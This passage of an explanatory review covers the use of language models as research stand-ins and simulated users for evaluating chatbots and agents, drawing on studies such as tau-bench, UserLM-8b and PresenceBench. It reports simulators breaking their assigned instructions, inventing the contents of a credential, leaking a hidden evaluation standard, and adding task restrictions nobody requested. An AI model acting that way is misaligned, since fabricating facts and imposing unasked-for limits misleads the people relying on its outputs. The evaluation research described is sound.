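Replacing a human wizard with a language model introduces other problems. The wizard's behavior now depends on a prompt that the researchers may not publish and a model that its provider may change during the study. The model can also invent facts and state them confidently. It does not remove the bias of a wizard who hopes for a certain result, because someone who knows the hypothesis usually writes the prompt. A study that uses one model also still has a sample of one wizard.

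### Scarecrows and reporting rules

*Scarecrows in Oz* (Williams, Matuszek and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "Scarecrow" (after the character who has no brain) for a language model that researchers use as a stopgap in a robot's software and openly describe as one. For example, a student who wants to study emotion in robots may first need software that turns spoken sentences into logical statements. Writing the grammar rules could take months, but a short prompt to ChatGPT can do the job well enough for the experiment. The term doesn't cover a language model that is the best available tool for a job and not a placeholder.

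Because robots are persuasive and ChatGPT could make false or prejudiced statements, Williams and colleagues were much more wary of letting it talk to people through a robot. Vrins's team had GPT-4 do roughly that within a year. Language models have improved a great deal since 2023, and fewer researchers now have a better component to replace them with, so the idea of a temporary stand-in fits fewer studies. The advice on reporting from Williams and colleagues has held up better. They asked researchers to name the model and its version, give the prompts, describe any extra training, and explain which ability the model replaced and why.

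Matuszek, Williams and colleagues (2025) expanded this into a set of guidelines. They identify five groups with a stake in HRI research and consider what each needs to know and how researchers can tell them. Organizing the rules this way is sensible because someone repeating a study needs the exact prompts, while a participant is more likely to want to know which company receives their words. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) is a similar effort in a neighboring field.

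Such rules are needed because the studies vary so much. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 papers that tested a real or simulated robot with a language model as a core part. It found that most of the work is exploratory and that setups, methods and measures vary widely. That is normal for a new subject, but it makes results hard to combine. If one team measures trust after ten minutes with GPT-4 and another measures task speed with a different robot and model, nobody can say whether the second study supports the first. The review's search ended in July 2025, so all the models in it are old.

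### Simulated users

The simplest way to replace participants is to have a model fill in their questionnaires. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) gave language models the questions from three HRI user studies, and GPT-4's answers correlated strongly with people's in two of them. Such answers could help a team choose which robot behaviors to test, but the correlation shows only that the model ranks the options much as people do. It would be perfect even if GPT-4 rated every behavior two points higher than people did.

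A simulated user has to hold a whole conversation. The benchmark τ-bench uses simulated users to test customer-service agents, which are language models that can look up and change a company's records. Each task gives the simulated customer private instructions, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent has to find out what the customer wants and follow the company's rules. Software then checks whether the records are correct.

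Most simulated users are ordinary chatbots prompted to act as a customer or user. But developers train chatbots to be clear, complete and cooperative, which real users often aren't. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model, UserLM-8b, to write the user's side of the conversation. They started with about 384,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o summarize what each user wanted without giving the details. They then trained a version of Llama 3 that hadn't yet had chatbot training to predict each user message from the summary and the conversation so far, and to predict when the user would leave.

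In several tests, UserLM-8b wrote much more like a person than GPT-4o did. On a measure of how varied the opening messages were, people scored 94.0%, UserLM-8b 94.6% and GPT-4o 74.4%. When the simulated user had asked a question and the other party was unsure of the answer, GPT-4o often dropped the user's role and answered the question itself. It stayed in the role only 39% of the time, compared with 94% for UserLM-8b.

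The team then had each simulator ask a GPT-4o assistant for help with 65 math and programming tasks. The assistant scored 74.6% with GPT-4o as the user and 57.4% with UserLM-8b. Naous and colleagues conclude that more realistic users expose weaknesses in the assistant. That is plausible, but no people did the same tasks, so nobody knows which score is closer to what the assistant would get with real users. UserLM-8b also conveyed less of the information the assistant needed, and it was far more likely to add demands that weren't part of the task, such as forbidding certain built-in functions (43.8%, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o). Some of the 17-point drop may come from these mistakes by the simulator.

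### How simulated users differ from real ones

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tests user simulators by comparing whole collections of real and simulated conversations. Asking people whether each simulated conversation looks real can miss a lot, because a thousand polite conversations may each look plausible although real users are not all polite. The researchers took about 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects, from health to job applications, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks with a chatbot. They then compared real and simulated users on eight dimensions, including length, emotion, spelling and grammar errors, and what users seemed to know.

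For categories such as feedback, the gap between the two collections is half the sum of the differences in each category's share. If 80% of real messages contain no feedback and 20% contain praise, while the simulated shares are 40% and 60%, the gap is (40 + 40) / 2 = 40 percentage points. A perfect match scores 0. The table shows some of the results. The generic persona specified only that the model was a human user, while the tailored persona described a suitable person, such as someone newly diagnosed with diabetes.

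| | User's words per conversation | Gap in feedback | Gap in personal information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real users | 150 | | |
| UserLM-8b | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic persona | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, tailored persona | 524 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic persona | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, tailored persona | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |

The simulated users generally wrote more, praised the chatbot more and revealed more about themselves than real users did. Tailored personas made them reveal even more, presumably because a model tends to repeat the biographical details it is given. UserLM-8b was closest to real users on most measures, but some of the real conversations came from the collection it was trained on, which gave it an advantage. It also failed to reproduce how people's emotions vary by subject. For example, real users expressed sadness more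 often when writing songs and poems than when inventing brand names.

UserLM-8b did much worse as a customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators do the same 165 τ-bench tasks with the same agent. They scored each simulator's similarity to people from 0 to 100, averaging six measures of how it wrote, reacted, rated the agent and affected the agent's success. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best simulator scored 76.0. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 and sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. A model that writes like a typical ChatGPT user can evidently still be bad at following detailed instructions for playing a customer.

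The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often, up to 77.8% of the time, with most general-purpose simulators, which were easier to deal with. About 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. The agent did worse with UserLM-8b and three other specialized simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following instructions, so the lower success rates don't necessarily mean that these simulators are more realistic.

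Zhou's team also tried to fix the problem with a prompt based on the differences it had found. On 50 tasks, some of GPT-5-mini's behavior became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was a small test of one prompt, so a different prompt might work.

The participants in this study were role-playing too, and they judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the software had marked as failures. The software may have been too strict, but a customer who can't see the company's records may not know that the agent changed the wrong order.

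### Whose behavior the simulator copies

A simulator can match the average user and still be wrong about many users. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 τ-bench shopping tasks at six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it completed in all five. The agent's average success rate with simulated users was therefore 50% by design. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with white American speakers of Standard American English, but only 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

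The near-perfect match for the first group is misleading. Seshadri and colleagues measured the gap between human and simulated success at each level of difficulty. The average size of the gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. For US participants as a whole, the agent did better than the simulation predicted on the hardest tasks (30.8% success instead of the predicted 0%) and worse on some moderate ones (39.0% instead of 60%), so the errors partly canceled out.

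Part of the gap on the hardest tasks comes from how the team chose them. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the tasks at the 0% level were probably easier than that rate suggests. The choice of tasks can't explain the difference between the two groups of speakers, because both did tasks from the same set. But the groups differed in race as well as dialect, and each had only about 40 people in most age bands, so the study can't establish exactly what caused the agent's difficulty.

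### Simulators that break their own rules

A simulated user can also fail at its assigned role, whether or not it resembles a person. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested seven simulators on 375 customer-service tasks with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which simulator played the customer. A developer who compared two agents using different simulators could easily mistake the simulators' effect for a difference between the agents.

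In 24.4% of the agent's successes, the simulated customer had broken at least one of its instructions. Most often, it gave information before the agent asked. One customer gave its name and number at the start of a call about a phone problem, although the task partly tested whether the agent would ask for them. These violations hardly changed the agent's success rate, so the benchmark's scores wouldn't reveal them. On the telecom tasks, the agent succeeded 94.7% of the time whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini played the customer, but Sonnet followed all its instructions in only 47% of conversations and GPT-4.1-mini in 74%.

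These counts come from another model, Claude Opus 4.8, which both wrote the criteria and applied them. A simple software check found 54 telecom conversations in which the simulated customer had skipped a required action. Opus had found nothing wrong in 23 of them, so the true rate of violations may be higher.

*PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) set a stricter standard for its simulated user. The benchmark measures whether chatbots give better answers when they receive a description of the user's mental state, for example that the user has little capacity for complexity just now. The researchers work for Area2 AI, the company that developed this way of describing mental states. In six of the 30 scenarios, a simulated user with private facts and rules about when to reveal them talked freely with the chatbot. The team decided beforehand that the simulator would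 fail if a human reviewer made a serious complaint and the resulting audit confirmed even one factual or procedural violation.

The audit confirmed two problems with the simulated user. It had invented the contents of a credential and a timestamp, and it had mentioned the "oracle", the hidden standard for judging success, which no real user would know about. The team therefore did not report how many turns the chatbots took to solve a problem or what that cost, since those results depended on the simulator behaving properly.

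Setting the rule in advance was good practice, but Arroyo Gallego and colleagues should have left human ratings of the simulated conversations out of their main analysis, where they make up 120 of the 599 comparisons. Three of eight tests showed a clear benefit from telling the chatbot about the user's state when these ratings were included, and only two did when they were excluded.

### Why a million conversations can still be wrong

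Simulated users are attractive because they are cheap. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, one of the more reliable simulators cost about 1.75 cents per conversation, so 10,000 conversations would cost $175, excluding the cost of running the agent. Ten thousand people would cost £22,500 at the medical-advice trial's rate of £2.25 each. Simulated users are also available at any hour, and a team can give them the same tasks after every change to its product.

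A larger sample reduces random error, which comes from the luck of which conversations happen to be in it. It does nothing about systematic error, which is the difference between how simulated and real users behave on average. Suppose an agent succeeds with 64% of real customers but 74% of simulated ones. The typical total error of the simulated estimate, in percentage points, is

√(10² + 74 × 26 / n)

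where n is the number of conversations. Only the second term shrinks as n grows.

| Conversations | Margin of error with simulated users | Typical total error with simulated users | Typical error with real customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | ±8.6 | 10.9 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | ±2.7 | 10.1 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 | 10.0 | 0.5 |

With 10,000 simulated conversations, the team would report 74%, plus or minus one percentage point, but the estimate would be off by ten points. The team could have got an equally accurate estimate from about 23 real customers.

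The error would matter less if it were the same for every agent, because the team could still see which was best. SimulatorArena, a study cited in *MirrorBench* (2026), provides some evidence that it is. Its simulated users with profiles ranked AI assistants much as people did, although only on math tutoring and document writing.

But the error can also favor one agent. Suppose agent A rarely asks questions and agent B is good at asking for missing details. With real customers, who leave things out, A succeeds 60% of the time and B 66%. Simulated customers volunteer everything, so A rises to 76% and B only to 74%. With 10,000 simulated conversations for each agent, the team would choose the wrong one with a p-value of about .001. Using several simulators wouldn't necessarily help, since most of them say too much.

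### When to simulate and when to recruit

Simulation is best for finding faults. If a simulated customer persuades an agent to give a refund that company policy forbids, the agent has a problem if a real customer, even an unusual one, could have sent the same messages. Finding no faults is much less informative, because the simulated users may never have acted impatient, vague or confused enough to cause one. Developers can also use simulated users to check that an update hasn't broken anything, and researchers can use them to test a study's software before participants arrive.

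A team should recruit people when it wants to know how often something happens to users or which of two similar systems serves them better. It also needs human participants when it studies trust, loneliness or what someone decides to do about a headache. A simulated user can produce a trust rating, but it has nothing to lose if the advice is wrong. Naous and colleagues, who built a simulator, still think researchers need to work with real experts in fields such as law and science.

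Often the best plan is to use both simulated users and people. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users for a broad comparison of agents, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each subject area to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. The second step can be fairly small. If a simulator gives a success rate of 74% and the true rate is 64%, about 160 conversations, each with a different person, have an 80% chance of revealing the difference. Before the second step, the team should decide how many rule violations it will tolerate, then check a sample of the simulated conversations for them.

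The team could also use the human results to correct the simulated ones. They would measure the average gap between the two on the tasks that people did, then subtract it from the simulated average for all tasks. With one simulated run per task, the corrected estimate improves on the human results alone only if human and simulated outcomes on the same task correlate at more than about 0.5. The simulated patients in the medical-advice trial poorly predicted which cases people would find hard, so this correction can easily add more noise than it removes.

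The human check should include the people who will use the system. If the team in Seshadri's study had checked only with speakers of Standard American English, they would have found that the simulation got the average success rate right, and they might then have released an agent that served other customers much worse.
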